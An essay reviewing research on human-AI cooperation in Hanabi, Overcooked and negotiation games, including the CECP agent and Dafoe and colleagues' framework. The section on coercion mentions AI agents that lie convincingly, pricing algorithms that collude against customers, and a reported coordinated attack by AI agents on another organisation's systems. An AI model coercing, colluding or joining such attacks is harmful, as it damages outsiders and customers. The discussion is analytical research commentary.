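*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that the best average score rule-based agents had reached with people in Hanabi was 15 out of 25, compared with 17 for pairs of people on an online platform. The score for pairs of people is uncertain because, as *The Hanabi Challenge* notes, people playing online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. By 2021, learning agents played slightly better than rule-based ones, but people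 still considered the rule-based agents better teammates.

### Progress since 2019

*OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that the 2019 Overcooked agents stopped making progress when people varied their play, for example by leaving plates on several counters. This happened even in the simplest kitchen, and it affected all the agents, including the one trained with a human imitator. They stood in corners or kept putting down and picking up the same onion.

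Training with more varied partners helped. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. The agent trained on a range of conventions scored higher with them than the average for games with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained their agent, CECP, with partners of different habits and skill levels in a wide range of computer-generated kitchens. CECP also had to predict what the kitchen would look like after each move, which depends partly on what the partner does. Seventy-three people then played with CECP and five other agents in two kitchens that were new to CECP. They scored highest with CECP, although four of the other agents had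 trained in those kitchens. They also found CECP more adaptable and less frustrating.

CECP adjusts to how good its partner is. With two soups unfinished, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was a well-trained program, which could be expected to help finish the other soup. With a less trained partner, it walked to the other pot and completed that soup itself, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

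All of CECP's training partners were programs, so an agent apparently doesn't have to practise with people to cooperate with them. Carroll and colleagues had thought this possible, suggesting that training one agent in many kitchens might force it to learn general habits that people could follow. However, CECP's kitchens varied only in layout, and the job was always to make soup.

These games also test only part of cooperative skill, because both players receive the same score and have no terms to negotiate. Lewis and colleagues built a point-maximising program that had a similar weakness in bargaining. It reached agreement far more often with another program than with people.

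### An assistant with nothing to bargain over

An assistant that works for one person may have little need to negotiate. Dafoe and colleagues call this relationship "vertical" because the person is in charge and the machine should do what the person intends. If the machine's goals match the user's, they have no conflict of interest. Bargaining, trust and commitment matter mainly in "horizontal" relationships, where several people's interests count. On this view, a program that checks one person's spreadsheet needs to be accurate and follow instructions, and skill at bargaining would add nothing.

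But an assistant can share its user's goal only if it knows what that goal is. In an Overcooked example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), onion soup scores more efficiently, but the person dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained only for the score spoils the person's tomato soups. The agent cooks well and has no selfish motive, but it lacks understanding, the first item on Dafoe and colleagues' list.

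A vertical job can also involve horizontal problems. One of Kraus's examples is an agent that schedules meetings for its user. The agent and the user may agree completely on the best time, but the user's colleagues may prefer another, so the agent has to work out a time with them.

### Rules in place of skill

Outside rules can sometimes produce cooperation between players who have no cooperative skill. In the prisoner's dilemma that Dafoe and colleagues use, each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A lone defector earns 1.5, and the other player loses 0.5. Suppose a contract fines anyone who defects 0.6. Each player then does better by cooperating, earning 1 rather than 0.9 if the other cooperates and losing 0.5 rather than 0.6 if the other defects, so two selfish players would both cooperate. In an experiment by Makovi and colleagues, rewards and punishments together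 had a similar effect on people who thought they were playing with machines.

Predictability can also help an agent gain cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues list clarity as one of tit-for-tat's strengths, since a partner can easily learn how it will respond. GPT-5.2 won a lot of cooperation by announcing a strategy of this kind and mostly following it.

Dafoe and colleagues could accept all of this, because commitment and institutions are on their own list. The objection is to the idea that the AI itself must have the skill. But if it doesn't, somebody has to write the rules in advance, and Kraus's example of the selling agent shows where this is difficult. Predictability also has a drawback if it leaves people to do all the adapting. The Overcooked agents that always took the same route around the kitchen were easy to predict, and people learned to stay out of their way. A team's score doesn't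 measure how much of the work of cooperating the person did.

### Skill used against people

An AI can also use each of the four capabilities to coerce. An AI that understands a supplier's needs also knows the supplier's weaknesses, and one that can write believable promises can also lie convincingly. In the version of Chicken that Dafoe and colleagues use, both players get 1 if they both swerve and nothing if they both drive straight. If only one swerves, that player gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. A player who can prove that she will not swerve prevents a crash, but she also takes three quarters of the total payoff.

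Even honest cooperation can hurt people outside the group. Bidders at an auction can agree to keep the price down. Dafoe and colleagues cite research suggesting that pricing algorithms may make collusion between companies more likely, even without explicit communication. In July 2026, many AI agents coordinated in an attack on another organisation's computer systems, as METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August.

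Dafoe and colleagues still expect large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. They argue that better cooperation directly helps the people who cooperate, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both improve remain evenly matched. They add that larger cooperative groups have tended to outdo smaller parasitic ones in evolution and history.

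They present this as a hypothesis that depends heavily on the gains being widely shared. In Anthropic's market, people with the stronger model got better prices than people with the weaker one. Collusion also benefits the negotiators at the expense of customers, who pay the higher price and have no part in the negotiation. The historical argument is weak evidence about welfare, since a group can grow and prosper at the expense of those it displaces.

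Dafoe and colleagues also suggest that researchers focus on skills that favour cooperation over coercion. People can ignore cheap talk if listening to it doesn't benefit them, and a contract needs the consent of both sides. But in a game of chicken, a driver can commit not to swerve without the other driver's consent, and so coerce the other into swerving.

### Is an AI without cooperative skill less useful?

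The Overcooked results support the claim that cooperative skill is useful when people and an AI work side by side, but they don't show that it is a prerequisite. People completed soups with the 2019 agents that had never trained with a model of human play, and in two of the five kitchens the best of those agents did about as well as the agent that had. There is less direct evidence about how much cooperative skill adds in bargaining.

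It is also hard to tell from the comparisons whether an agent cooperates better or plays better on its own. Carroll and colleagues raised this problem about mixed teams of people and AI that had done well in competitive video games, because the AI's individual ability may have explained the teams' success. Training with varied partners could likewise have improved CECP's cooking as well as its cooperation.

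Zhang and colleagues came closer to separating the two in a simpler game, where a pair of agents must meet at one of two goals. They compared CECP with an agent that trained in varied environments but only with itself. That agent did well with a familiar partner even when the goals were in new places, so it could handle the task. With an unfamiliar partner, it scored about half as much as CECP. However, all the partners in this game were programs.

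A test with people could vary task skill and cooperative skill independently. The negotiating agent would have one component that calculates what each deal is worth and another that estimates the partner's priorities. Researchers would check that changing the second component doesn't affect the agent's calculations, then weaken one component, both or neither. If cooperative skill is only helpful, better calculation should raise the joint surplus by about the same amount with or without it. If it is a prerequisite, better calculation should raise the surplus very little without it. For instance, better calculation might raise the surplus from 40 to 45 per cent of the maximum when the agent estimates its partner's priorities poorly, and from 50 to 80 per cent when it estimates them well.

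Crandall and colleagues compared the same algorithm with and without messages. But in the games without messages, the human players could not send any either. The comparison therefore measures the value of two-way communication and cannot isolate the AI's own skill at communicating.

### Will people refuse to work with it?

People sometimes avoid an AI that is a poor partner. They walked away from many negotiations with the point-maximising program, and they considered rule-based Hanabi agents better teammates than stronger learning agents. But people also use calculators and search engines every day without expecting cooperative skill from them. In *Choose Your Agent*, most players who wanted AI help preferred the adviser, often because it left them in control.

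Skill does not guarantee acceptance either. Yasseri and colleagues point out that S++ lost its advantage over human partners when people knew it was a bot. The acceptance claim is therefore the least settled of the three. People may care more about control, or about what kind of partner they have, than about how well it cooperates.

Ratings alone cannot show whether cooperative skill is a prerequisite, because someone may dislike an AI and still work with it. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems. It includes a study in which 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learning agent. The task stays the same while the partner changes, but the two agents may also differ in how well they play.

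*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) had publicly available Hanabi agents play one another and measured the results before choosing some of them to play with people. The same procedure could identify two agents that score equally well with copies of themselves but differ in how well they adapt to unfamiliar partners. People would play a few games with each agent, then choose one for more games at a fixed fee that didn't depend on their score. The experimenters could then raise the fee for playing with the less adaptable agent. If the acceptance claim is right, many people should still choose the more adaptable one, even when that means giving up a substantial amount of money.

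### Is an AI without cooperative skill unsafe?

A lack of cooperative skill can cause accidents. Dafoe and colleagues note that self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with assertive human drivers, even those who only inched forward at a junction. But the cars lacked the specific ability to understand other people's intentions, and engineers could also reduce the danger with lower speeds or separate lanes.

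As a general rule, the safety claim fails because cooperative skill does not give an AI good intentions. It may help a well-intentioned AI avoid harm, but an agent that serves only its own side can do more damage if it is good at winning trust. Dafoe and colleagues take an agent's basic preferences as given and leave the problem of matching them to what people intend to a separate field, AI alignment.

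Wang and colleagues varied an agent's aims through its instructions. A fuller experiment would also vary skill and include a third person outside the deal who can lose money from it. If lack of skill is the main danger, less skilled agents should cause larger losses whatever their instructions. If aims matter more, greater skill should reduce other people's losses when the agent serves everyone and increase them when it serves only its own side. Researchers could test these predictions in a game with small sums, but the results would not show how often a capable AI would cause severe harm outside the laboratory.

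The experiment should also keep observing people after the AI is removed. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles with different kinds of automatic braking and steering. The researchers tracked how drivers gave way to each other over several rounds, and again after switching the assistance off. They found effects on reciprocity that the immediate task results would not have shown.
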